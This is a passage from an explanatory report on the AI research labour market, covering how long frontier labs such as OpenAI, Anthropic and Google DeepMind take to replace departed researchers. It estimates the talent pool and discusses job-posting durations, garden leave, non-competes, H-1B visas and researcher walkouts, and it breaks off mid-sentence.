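# How fast frontier AI labs can replace departed researchers through hiring

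## What has to happen before a departed researcher is replaced?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of the day. These companies need enormous amounts of computing power and people who know how to use it, and those people often change employers. How long it takes to replace a departed researcher by hiring depends on how many people can do the job, whether any of them wants to move, what their current contracts allow, and how much a newcomer has to learn about the lab's own systems.

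The workforce is fairly small. Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Only some of them could do important work on a new frontier model, and estimates of how many vary widely.

The faster a lab can replace researchers who leave, the less bargaining power its researchers have when they object to what it is doing, and the sooner it would recover from a walkout.

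### What researchers at a frontier lab do

Most frontier models are large language models, and labs build them in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing and code. In post-training, the lab turns that model into something people can use. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

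The labs' job advertisements describe the work in some detail. For pretraining, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* lists sample projects such as preparing large datasets, comparing how efficiently different model designs use computing power, and spreading one training job over thousands of chips. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* is for the team that keeps the main training run going. During a launch, team members answer alerts on evenings and weekends, and they have to work out whether a fault lies in a broken chip, the network or the way the model is learning. The salary is £250,000 to £435,000, before shares.

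Post-training staff similarly combine experiments with repair work. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* describes a team whose researchers pursue their own research agendas and debug a large shared codebase. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* describes a team that decides which improvements may enter the final reinforcement-learning run and then monitors that run, which the company calls "babysitting".

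Evaluation, which means measuring what a model can do, now involves more than writing tests. In its job posting *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, OpenAI seeks recruits who will also build the simulated tasks on which models train and help steer the company's largest training runs. Infrastructure staff make all of this run fast and without interruption. Anthropic, for instance, recruits engineers to write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, for Google's TPU chips.

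Coding takes up only part of a researcher's week. Researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described tasks in six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The research group Epoch AI has since divided a lab's research into more than sixty tasks. A replacement has to take over the departed researcher's share of these tasks, including judging which experiments deserve scarce computing time.

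### Common skills and rare ones

Strong programming is a common skill, and able people can learn machine learning on the job. Anthropic states on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning and about half have PhDs. It adds that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering, so job titles are a poor guide to how hard someone would be to replace.

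Experience of very large training runs is much rarer, because only a handful of companies conduct them. Writing fast code for AI chips is also a specialised skill. Another is what people in the field call research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and drop bad ones without constant guidance. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, describes research taste as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop. The interviews covered AI safety organisations, only some of them frontier labs, so they are indirect evidence about pretraining teams, but OpenAI's evaluation job advertisement explicitly asks for research taste.

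A frontier-capable researcher is a person who could contribute to training a frontier model without first learning the field. Such a person would still lack the departed researcher's knowledge of the particular lab: its code, its data, the quirks of its chips, and which earlier experiments failed and why. In its advertisement for the London team, Anthropic promises recruits institutional knowledge that will grow in ways that "can't be easily transferred". Although this is recruiting copy, it also fairly describes why those recruits would be hard to replace if they resigned.

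### The four stages

Replacement has four stages.

1. **Finding a willing candidate.** The lab needs someone who can do the work and would consider moving.
2. **Time to hire.** This runs from the opening of the post to a signed offer.
3. **Start delay.** This runs from the signed offer to the first day of work. It includes notice periods, visas and garden leave, a period in which a departing employee still receives pay but may not work for a competitor.
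4. **Ramp-up time.** This runs from the first day of work to full productivity.

The search overlaps with the time to hire when the lab opens the position before it has anyone in mind. The two are still worth separating, because faster interviews don't help when suitable candidates don't exist or don't want the job. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs*, a research lead at the research institute Ai2 writes that it often feels impossible to hire the candidates one wants, or even to interest them. Ai2 is not a frontier lab, and the richest labs presumably fare better. Job listings are a poor guide to how the search is going because a single listing might produce one hire, ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*

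The later stages of hiring can also cause delays. Anthropic gives candidates time to consider an offer and finish interviewing elsewhere. It sponsors visas, but warns that it cannot obtain one for every role and candidate. Fortune (2025) reported that rival companies were using strict noncompete agreements, which bar people from joining a competitor for a time, to keep elite researchers.

This example, with invented dates, combines the stages. A researcher with three years on a lab's pretraining team resigns and leaves on 1 February. Colleagues take over the on-call shifts that week, so the training run continues, but two planned experiments stop. The lab opens the post on 15 February. Most of the people it wants already work for competitors, and several decline because they are waiting for their shares to vest, which happens gradually while they stay with their employer. One researcher at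 a rival goes through the interviews, considers a counter-offer and signs on 15 May. After three months of garden leave, the recruit starts on 15 August. The recruit knows how to train a large model but has never seen this lab's code, and reaches full productivity six months later, on 15 February the following year.

The post stood empty for six and a half months. If the recruit's output then rose evenly from nothing to the full level over six months, the lab lost another three months of work, for a total of nine and a half. This leaves out the hours colleagues spent interviewing candidates and explaining the work to the recruit. The recruit's move also left a vacancy at the rival.

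The lab could instead have hired a gifted software engineer from outside the field, who might have signed sooner and had no garden leave to serve, but would have needed longer to become productive. The lab could also have moved someone from another team. According to MATS Research, labs rely heavily on internal hiring for the engineers who put safety research into production models, because internal candidates already know the company's systems. An internal move shortens the ramp-up time but leaves a gap on the person's old team.

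### Headcount, research capacity and position

A lab's "recovery" from a departure can mean reaching any of three goals, and the lab reaches them at different times.

A lab has restored its headcount when it has as many researchers as before, which in the illustration happens on 15 August. Restoring research capacity takes longer. Research capacity is the amount of work a lab's staff can do, counted in fully productive full-time researchers, and the imagined lab regains it only the following February. Restoring the lab's position relative to its rivals is harder still, because they kept working throughout. On 15 February the lab is working at its old speed but is nine and a half researcher-months behind where it would have been without the departure.

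Google DeepMind shows that headcount can be a poor guide to a lab's capacity, but also that the gap between the two is easy to overstate. By Zeki's figures, the lab hired roughly two people in research and advanced engineering for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023, so its headcount was still growing. Nolan reported that 19.2% of the people who left over the previous twelve months specialised in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images and sound as well as text), against 15.6% of those who joined. These percentages show that the mix of skills shifted, but they do not establish a net loss in the field, as Zeki takes them to. At two arrivals per departure, every 100 leavers would take about 19 such specialists with them and 200 joiners would bring about 31. The figures also do not account for seniority. A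 count of leavers gives Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Google's Gemini models and left for OpenAI in June 2026, the same weight as someone two years out of university.

Hiring experienced people from a competitor helps with capacity, though perhaps less than the recruits' records suggest. Interconnects' *Burning out* describes such hiring as a brief shortcut that doesn't change the long-term dynamic, arguing that a team's culture affects the result more than its individual members do.

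A lab that only returns to its old size loses its position relative to competitors, because the leading labs have been growing so fast. Zeki put the annual growth of research and engineering staff at roughly 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic, compared with 27% for DeepMind. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers, and one spends a year only replacing people who left. The other would end the year with 1,970 researchers at OpenAI's growth rate, or 2,520 at Anthropic's. Staff numbers are a crude measure of progress, and neither company can keep growing like this for long. A lab falls further behind if its former staff now work for competitors, and 60% of the people who left DeepMind in those twelve months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

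Lab leaders feel this pressure keenly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes their dilemma: they can slow down and risk falling behind, or press ahead and risk losing control. Departures that affected every lab equally would instead slow the whole field and leave the labs' ranking roughly unchanged.

### Ordinary turnover, lost leaders and mass departures

Ordinary turnover, the steady loss of people that any employer has, is high at frontier labs. A 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire put retention among employees hired over the previous two years at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI, according to Fortune. Labs plan for this turnover. They recruit all year, colleagues can cover for those who leave, and vacancies come one at a time.

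Losing a few leaders barely changes a lab's headcount, but the lab can lose a research direction and the person others came to work with. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two fellow AlphaFold researchers soon followed. In August, four more senior figures, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, left Google DeepMind to found a company. Small labs are more exposed to such losses. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost a group of key employees to OpenAI within about a week in January 2026, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). A fourth co-founder had left by August, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) noted that such exits can interrupt projects and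 unsettle the people who remain.

A mass departure is the exit of a large share of a lab's researchers within days or weeks, often for a common reason. Research on other kinds of employer suggests that it does more harm than the same number of exits spread over a year. The management paper *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* notes that earlier studies had found no consistent link between an organisation's turnover rate and its performance. It proposes that the damage depends on how good the leavers were, how closely together they left, which positions they held, and how able the remaining staff and the newcomers are. A companion summary, *All Turnover Is Not Created Equal*, describes losing workers all at once, and losing them from core functions, as especially damaging.

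Two features of AI labs probably make this worse. First, newcomers learn from senior colleagues, and interviewees told MATS Research that each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality suffers. After a mass departure, a lab has many newcomers to train and has lost the people who would have taught them. Second, if half a team resigns over safety, some of the best candidates to replace them will have the same objection, and a larger salary may not overcome it.

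### Why the speed of replacement matters

The leverage researchers gain by threatening to leave depends roughly on how much their employer would lose before it found an adequate substitute. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best researchers are so scarce that they hold "enormous leverage" over their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. But OpenAI attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology, and executives had other reasons to adapt, including a public backlash. The leverage also has limits, as OpenAI fired three employees around the same time, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

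A single resignation seldom forces a lab to act. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Anthropic could fill one post, but according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the case was unusual because two senior colleagues who stayed publicly backed some of his claims, which raised the possibility of a shared grievance.

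Researchers can act collectively without resigning. Fortune (2026) reported that a campaign against military contracts at DeepMind has included plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. The forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for some months once enough of their peers at every frontier lab have made the same pledge. Such a stoppage slows a lab until the staff return or the lab replaces them. But participants could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas in the United States would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

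A reader of the proposal suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The proposer answered that labs still need their researchers but that the window for a walkout may be closing. Axios found that some researchers have the same worry about their own careers, because AI systems may take over more of the work of improving AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI programs that write and test software, has recently been doubling about every month, measured at list prices. This figure measures usage, not how much of a missing colleague's work the agents can do.

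## How many people could do the work?

Two executives who recruited AI researchers estimated that fewer than 1,000 people could build a new frontier model. Zeki Data counted 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at ten AI companies. These figures cover different groups, and how hard it is to replace a departed researcher depends on which group the replacement has to come from.

### The insiders' estimates

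In December 2024, Naveen Rao, vice-president of AI at the data company Databricks, answered "Yeah" when asked in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* whether fewer than 1,000 researchers were capable of building a new frontier model. He expected the number of people who build and manage computing infrastructure to grow, but he compared finding a top-tier researcher to looking for the basketball player LeBron James. His example was Noam Shazeer, whom Google had rehired that year because, in Rao's view, another researcher like him would be very hard to find.

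Some infrastructure engineers are just as hard to find. Rao described a former colleague, by then at OpenAI, as arguably the world's best programmer of graphics chips. Rao said every answer from an OpenAI model ran through this man's code, and estimated the savings from it at $4 billion.

David Luan gave a more detailed estimate in August 2025. He had led research and engineering at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and was then running Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) lab, which GeekWire reports he has since left. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath asked him how many people could conceive and carry out the entire training of a frontier model. Luan said it depended on how generous one wanted to be, but he would trust probably fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. He said another 500 or so would be extremely valuable contributors, as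 long as enough of the 150 were already on the project. He agreed with Heath that the total was probably still under 1,000.

Neither man explained how he had arrived at his number. In both interviews, which appeared in The Verge, the interviewer supplied the figure of 1,000, so the men's answers are weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Both men also had reasons to think of people like themselves as scarce. Rao had sold his start-up to Databricks for $1.3 billion, and Amazon had hired Luan along with most of his start-up's technical team. But they had worked with many of the people they were counting, and an outsider would struggle to make a better guess.

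The difference between Luan's 150 and his other 500 is mainly whether a lab would trust them with the money. Databricks lost money to inexperience when it trained its DBRX model, released in 2024. The company had boasted of spending $10 million on the training run, but its chief executive later admitted, in Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI*, that it had spent about $20 million on computing, of which only $4 million went on the run that produced the model. Much of the rest went on downtime and beginners' mistakes. Luan expected the remaining big research problems to need computing clusters costing tens of billions of dollars, and no lab could afford to waste four-fifths of that.

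Luan also argued that a lab can't make up for missing experts by hiring more average researchers. When a company writes a word processor, one engineer can build the save function while another handles cloud storage. But in a frontier model, choices about pretraining, reinforcement learning and speed all affect one another, sometimes unpredictably, so he would rather have ten of the best people than a hundred middling ones. If he is right, a lab that loses five of its ten leading researchers can't replace them with fifty average ones, but it only has to find five people as good. OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field with far larger technical teams than Luan recommends, so his argument presumably applies to the core of a training project, not a whole lab.

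### What other counts include

Conference papers offer a more systematic way to count researchers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It treats them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and also tracks roughly the top 2%. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, about a quarter of those submitted.

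MacroPolo reports what share of these researchers work in each country, but not how many there are. If every paper had four authors who appeared on no other paper, the top tier would contain about 10,700 people, and an elite one-tenth that size would contain about 1,070. The second number is close to the insiders' estimates, but that is a coincidence of assuming four authors. Papers also measure a different skill from the one frontier labs need. A theorist can publish at NeurIPS every year without running a job on thousands of chips, while many people at frontier labs can't publish their most valuable work.

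By contrast, the labs' headcounts are too broad because they include all employees, such as lawyers and salespeople. OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, which cites the Financial Times. Sources conflict on Anthropic's headcount. Palazzolo's company profile, last updated in May 2026, gives around 3,000 employees, while Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) gives roughly 5,000 in June.

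Anthropic is unlikely to have added 2,000 people in a few weeks, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong or out of date. Epoch AI warns that reports of staff numbers are sporadic and that a figure published today may be months old. Comparisons between labs are also unreliable. Epoch AI's database of AI companies covers only the main AI division at Google, but its OpenAI figure includes many support staff whose Google counterparts may work in other divisions.

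These totals don't separate researchers from other staff, but job advertisements allow a rough estimate. Denain and Hutcheson found that in March 2026 research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related roles made up about 30% at each. If existing staff were split the same way, Anthropic would have between 360 and 600 researchers and OpenAI about 315.

The real numbers are probably higher, because both companies were expanding their sales teams especially quickly at the time and may have listed research engineering jobs under another heading. Even these low figures add up to between 675 and 915 people, and they exclude Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs. Either many researchers at the leading labs fall short of the standard Rao and Luan had in mind, or the pool is now larger than 1,000.

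Zeki's count of 20,900 is closer to the right group because it covers only research and advanced engineering, but much of that work has little to do with frontier language models. If specialists in language and multimodal models are as common across all ten companies as among DeepMind's recent joiners and leavers (roughly 16% to 19%), there are between 3,300 and 4,000 of them. This rough estimate may well be too low. The proportion is presumably higher at OpenAI and Anthropic, since DeepMind does a lot of other science, and many infrastructure engineers wouldn't count as language-model specialists.

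The table shows how much the definition matters to a lab that needs to replace 100 people.

| Who counts | Approximate number | Share of the group needed to fill 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust with a giant computing budget (Heath) | Under 150 | More than two-thirds |
| Those people plus Luan's "extremely valuable contributors" (Heath) | 650 | 15% |
| Researchers who can build a new frontier model, according to Rao (The Verge) | Under 1,000 | More than 10% |
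| Language and multimodal specialists at ten companies (calculated from Zeki's figures) | 3,300 to 4,000 | 2.5% to 3% |
| NeurIPS authors in 2022, assuming four per paper (calculated from MacroPolo) | 10,700 | 1% |
| All research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies (Zeki) | 20,900 | 0.5% |

Most vacancies call for a frontier-capable researcher, a lower standard than being able to build a frontier model, so the estimate of several thousand people is usually more relevant than the estimate of 1,000. The estimate of 150 is relevant when a lab loses one of the few people who decide how to spend its computing budget.

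### Why a lab can recruit only some of them

Most of these people already work for the companies that compete to hire them. Suppose six labs employed all 650 people in Luan's two groups, about 108 each, and half of one lab's experts, 54 people, left the industry. To replace them all from the other five labs, it would have to persuade one in ten of those labs' 542 experts to move. Each rival would then have about eleven vacancies of its own. If only one in twenty were willing to move, the lab would fill half of the 54 vacancies.

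Labs are not equally attractive to researchers, so each has a different pool of potential recruits. *#2 AI Labs*, which repeats SignalFire's retention figures, adds that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These figures suggest that Anthropic could recruit from OpenAI much more easily than OpenAI could recruit from Anthropic.

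A lab that only wants to fill its vacancies also has to recruit in the same market as rivals that are adding posts. OpenAI, for example, would have had to hire about 12 people a day to reach its target of 8,000, though most of them would not have been researchers.

Part of the pool is in China. MacroPolo found that 47% of top-tier researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree there, up from 29% in 2019. Many had since moved to the United States, but a growing number were working in China's AI industry. Of the top-tier researchers in the United States, 75% had taken their first degree in either America or China. The share of top-tier researchers working outside their home country also fell, from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022. An American lab that wants to hire someone in Beijing has to persuade them to emigrate and then obtain a visa.

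Other senior researchers are committed to their own start-ups. The forecasting company FutureSearch has tried to count the people at new labs who previously held senior research or leadership posts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It identified two at Safe Superintelligence, run by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, between five and nine at Thinking Machines, and four or five at Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver. At Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean left Google to start, it counted the four founders.

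That makes between 15 and 20 people at four companies, which is very few compared with Zeki's 20,900. But if all of them are among the 150 people Luan would trust with a giant budget, the start-ups have taken at least a tenth of that group. Founders have more reason than employees to turn down a job offer, although a large company may be able to buy the whole team.

### How newcomers enlarge the pool

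Luan thought that newcomers could reach the front of the field quickly. He told Heath that some of the best people had started only three or four years earlier and had got there by working very hard on the right problems with the right colleagues. He found it counterintuitive that so few people really know what they are doing when it takes only a few years to become one of them. His explanation was that AI research has so many gaps that someone who asks four or five questions will reach a problem nobody has solved, and can then become the world's expert on it.

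Luan announced the Amazon lab in *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco* and invited applications from people in physics, mathematics and quantitative finance, regardless of experience. Anthropic has evidently taken a similar view, since about half of its technical staff arrived without a background in machine learning.

If it takes about three or four years to reach the frontier, people who entered the field after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 began to reach it in late 2025. That was after both interviews, so Rao's and Luan's estimates are probably too low for the end of 2026.

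A lab with an urgent vacancy cannot wait three or four years, so in practice it has to rely on people who began their training well before the vacancy arose. Luan said that junior recruits make a massive difference very fast, but he wanted to surround them with a few colleagues who had learned the lessons of earlier training runs. A lab that has just lost those colleagues would find this difficult.

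Changes in method may help newcomers too. Luan pointed out that a new way of training models gives outsiders a chance to catch up, because the techniques that established labs spent years perfecting then matter less. For instance, when models began to handle images as well as text, developers had to throw away many of their text-only optimisations, which he thought was part of how Google caught up with OpenAI. The Chinese company DeepSeek later skipped some of the earlier steps and went straight to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Luan was talking about companies, but the same probably holds for people, since ten years of experience is worth less when the most important methods are two years old.

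Universities produce many more people with a suitable education than the insiders' estimates might suggest. The *AI Talent Report* by President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers notes that American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in artificial intelligence in 2022, but another 1,484 in computer science. Many of the computer scientists could probably work for AI companies, as could thousands of researchers in fields like mathematics. More than half of the AI-related doctorates went to people who were not US citizens, so the number available to American labs depends partly on how many can stay in the country.

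Demand has grown faster than this supply. Between 2015 and 2022, job postings for AI software positions grew an average of 31.7% a year, while relevant doctorates rose 2.9% a year and bachelor's degrees 8.2%. The council warns that postings and degrees are not directly comparable. It also argues that a count of people working in AI is misleading, because a fast-growing industry attracts capable people from other occupations. A degree is also not essential, since OpenAI has hired researchers just out of high school.

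The strongest evidence that the pool can grow is the labs' own growth. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Even on the lower of the two estimates, Anthropic was ten times as large by May 2026, and OpenAI had reached nearly six times its 2023 size before it began its latest expansion. Sales staff account for part of this growth, but Zeki's growth rates, which exclude them, also show rapid expansion at both companies, and DeepMind's technical workforce was growing as well. The labs could not all have grown this much by hiring from one another, so many of the recruits must have come from outside. It is much harder to tell how many of them are as capable as the people who were already there.

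### Which companies attract AI workers

A large pool is of little use to a lab if the people in it would rather work elsewhere. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined which companies attracted AI workers between 2010 and 2022. They used a database of about 535 million employment records and counted a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They then followed people who left such jobs for another company in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia).

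AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, with the top tenth of firms increasing their share of hires from 55.8% to 73.0%. It was still less concentrated than hiring for other kinds of work, where the top tenth made about 83% of hires throughout.

Firms that had already hired many AI workers also found it slightly easier to attract more. The US estimates by Li and colleagues imply that a firm with ten times as many past AI hires as another would attract about eleven times as many new ones, compared with about nine times for other jobs. Past hiring may not be the cause, because a company that pays well and offers interesting work would attract more workers in both periods.

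Yet the leading firms often lost their places. The researchers defined each year's core as the top tenth of firms on a score that rises when a firm attracts workers from other well-placed firms. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of core firms in AI work were still in the core the following year, compared with 90.5% in non-AI work. Firms outside the core also had a better chance of entering it in AI work, at 3.6% a year compared with 1.1%.

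The data cover AI jobs in general, so they are only loose evidence about frontier labs. The ten highest-ranked American firms in 2022 included Walmart, General Motors and JPMorgan Chase as well as Alphabet and Meta. The data include only publicly traded companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, and they end just as the current boom began. Still, companies have continued to change position rapidly since then. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, and in 2026 it hired a Nobel laureate from DeepMind.

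## How long does it take to hire one researcher?

Filling one research post can take anywhere from five weeks to more than a year, measured from the day the lab opens the post to the recruit's first day. Interviews account for some of the difference, but the recruit's contract with their previous employer and their immigration status matter more, and the hiring lab has little control over either.

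### How long job adverts stay open

The most direct evidence on time to hire comes from a job board that specialises in AI evaluation, post-training and safety work. It collects listings every day from the careers pages of 94 companies and keeps them after the companies take them down. In August 2026 its operator published figures for 500 closed posts. The median post stayed open for 46 days. A quarter closed within 19 days, and another quarter were still up after 110. The median varied a lot by type of work.

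| Type of work | Median days open |
|---|---|
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 19 |
| Alignment and interpretability | 41 |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 47 |
| Red-teaming and safeguards | 52 |
| Human data and annotation | 74 |

The operator suspects that employers fill most post-training jobs from a list of candidates they already have. This is plausible, because 19 days leaves little time for someone new to apply, get through several interviews and consider an offer. But an employer might also take an advert down once enough people have applied, then spend another month interviewing them.

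The board counts a job as closed when the listing disappears from the employer's own site. Usually the employer has hired someone, but sometimes it has dropped the job or moved its careers page to new software. If a company takes an advert down and reposts it, one long search can look like two short ones.

Adverts can also stay up long after a company has hired someone. On 21 August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from a small job-tracking service, listed seven OpenAI adverts that were more than two years old. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been up for 3.2 years. FirstIn suggests that such adverts stay open because standards are high, the pay is wrong or nobody accepts. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI keeps them open to hire several people through each one.

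The 46-day median probably makes hiring look faster than it is. It leaves out the board's 623 posts that were still open at the time, which include the slowest searches. The operator also discarded listings open for more than two years as bad data, although OpenAI's old adverts suggest some are genuine. Many of the 94 companies are not frontier labs, and the board has no category for pretraining, where replacements may be hardest to find.

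Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which may lead to better figures. It should eventually allow the same calculation for those two labs alone, but it records when adverts came down, not when anyone signed a contract.

### Recruiting before a post opens

Labs also seek out researchers who haven't applied. Anthropic's job ad for a *Recruiter, AI Research* seeks someone to identify, engage and hire promising people. A recruiter who has kept in touch with a researcher for a year can move quickly when someone at the lab resigns. The official time to hire then looks short because it leaves out most of the year-long search, which happened before the post opened.

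According to Business Chief, nearly half of the people OpenAI hired over three years came from Apple, Google, Microsoft or Meta, so its recruiters have had some obvious places to look. Staff who used to work at those companies can presumably vouch for former colleagues, which saves time on assessment.

The candidate can still slow things down. Anthropic's policy is to let people finish interviewing elsewhere, so it may have to wait for a rival's interviews to end before it gets an answer. If the rival also makes an offer, the candidate has two to compare, and perhaps a counter-offer from their current employer.

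### How many researchers a lab can hire at once

A lab that loses many people needs to make many hires at once. OpenAI's plan to add about 3,500 employees by the end of 2026 gives some idea of how many people a lab can hire in a short time. The Financial Times reported the plan in March, citing two unnamed people with direct knowledge of it, according to Tetley (2026).

The plan requires OpenAI to hire 12 people a day, or 17 per working day, for growth alone. OpenAI also has to replace people who leave. If one in six employees left over a year, it would need to hire about 15 people a day instead of 12.

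Most of OpenAI's recruits are not researchers, so a pace of 12 hires a day does not mean a lab could replace 100 departed researchers in little more than a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* links much of the hiring to the company's push to sell AI agents to large businesses, which often need engineers on site to install them.

Research made up 7% of OpenAI's open roles in March and 12% of Anthropic's. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related work had grown over the previous year from 18% to 28% of open roles at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic. If 7% of OpenAI's 3,500 additional staff were researchers, it would gain about 245 researchers by the end of the year, or six a week. Replacing 100 departed researchers at that rate would take nearly 17 weeks, during which the research team would not grow.

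A lab can't simply move its sales recruiters to research hiring, because its own researchers are best able to judge whether a candidate understands large training runs. Interviewing takes time away from their experiments.

Job postings probably understate how many researchers a lab can hire. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 OpenAI postings for chip development and put them at 3% of the total, which implies roughly 700 postings, about 50 of them in research. OpenAI could hire far more than 50 researchers if each posting led to several hires, and recruiters may fill other research jobs without advertising them or list them as ordinary engineering jobs.

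Later figures suggest that OpenAI kept hiring quickly. FirstIn counted 749 open posts there in August, slightly more than the March total. Zeki estimated in the same month that OpenAI's research and engineering staff was growing by about 97% a year, not far below the rate of about 109% that the company-wide plan required. Zeki's category is much broader than research, but growth this fast would be surprising if OpenAI hired only one person per research advert.

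Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in early 2026 that the company's engineering team had probably quadrupled in a year, according to an interview transcript published by Versolexis. A team growing at that rate could lose a fifth of its members and return to its old size in about two months. But Cherny was talking about engineers, who are easier to find than experienced pretraining researchers.

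### Notice periods and garden leave

Once a researcher has signed an offer, how soon they can start depends heavily on where they work now. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids almost all non-compete clauses, so researchers there can usually join a competitor as soon as they leave, though they can't take their employer's code or trade secrets. Most employees in the state can also resign without notice, although two weeks is customary.

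In the summer of 2025, Cherny himself left Anthropic for Cursor, a start-up that makes a competing coding tool, and returned two weeks later. He called it his fastest job change ever and said he had missed Anthropic's mission. The two weeks included his entire time at Cursor, so Anthropic must have rehired him in even less. Anthropic already knew his work and hardly needed to interview him, so few replacements will be this quick. Even a three-month non-compete would have prevented both moves.

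British employers have more power to delay a move. An employment contract can require months of notice, and the employer can put the researcher on garden leave for all of it. English courts will also enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the business. These rules affect a large part of the field, since Google DeepMind is based in London and its American competitors recruit there.

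FutureSearch assumes in its forecasts for new AI companies that garden leave and non-competes last 6 to 12 months. It expects these restrictions to keep many senior recruits from starting at Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's start-up, until after August 2027. FutureSearch doesn't cite any contracts, so its forecasts are weak evidence of how common such long delays are, though they are consistent with Fortune's report of strict non-competes at some AI companies.

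Garden leave protects a lab's competitive position more than its research capacity. When a researcher resigns and goes on garden leave, the lab loses their work at once but keeps paying them, and a competitor has to wait up to a year to employ them. The lab may wait just as long for a replacement who is on garden leave from another lab. Some of what that recruit knows will be out of date after a year away, because AI research moves quickly.

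### American visas

Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens who need a work visa. The most common one for skilled workers is the H-1B, which ties the holder to a sponsoring employer. A researcher who already has an H-1B can usually move to another lab without entering the annual lottery, and may start as soon as the new employer has filed its petition. The visa therefore adds little delay when one American lab recruits from another.

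A researcher who has never held an H-1B may have to wait much longer. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Demand exceeds this limit, so employers enter their candidates in a lottery each March. Winners can't start until autumn, and the law firm Troutman (2025) gives 1 October 2026 as the earliest start date for the 2026 lottery. A recruit who signs in April, just after the lottery, has to wait for the following year's draw and could start about 18 months after signing if they win.

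Leading researchers can often instead use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit or lottery. It suits someone with prizes and well-known papers better than a gifted engineer whose best work is secret.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions. The fee mainly affected people a lab wanted to hire from abroad. It never applied to most moves between American labs, because the government's guidance exempted approved petitions to change employer, extend a stay or switch from another visa within the country, as Tarter Krinsky & Drogin's *USCIS Clarifies Its Guidelines concerning the New H1B $100,000 Filing Fee* explains. A frontier lab could easily afford $100,000 for a researcher it badly needed, so the H-1B lottery was the bigger obstacle.

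The courts have since blocked the fee:

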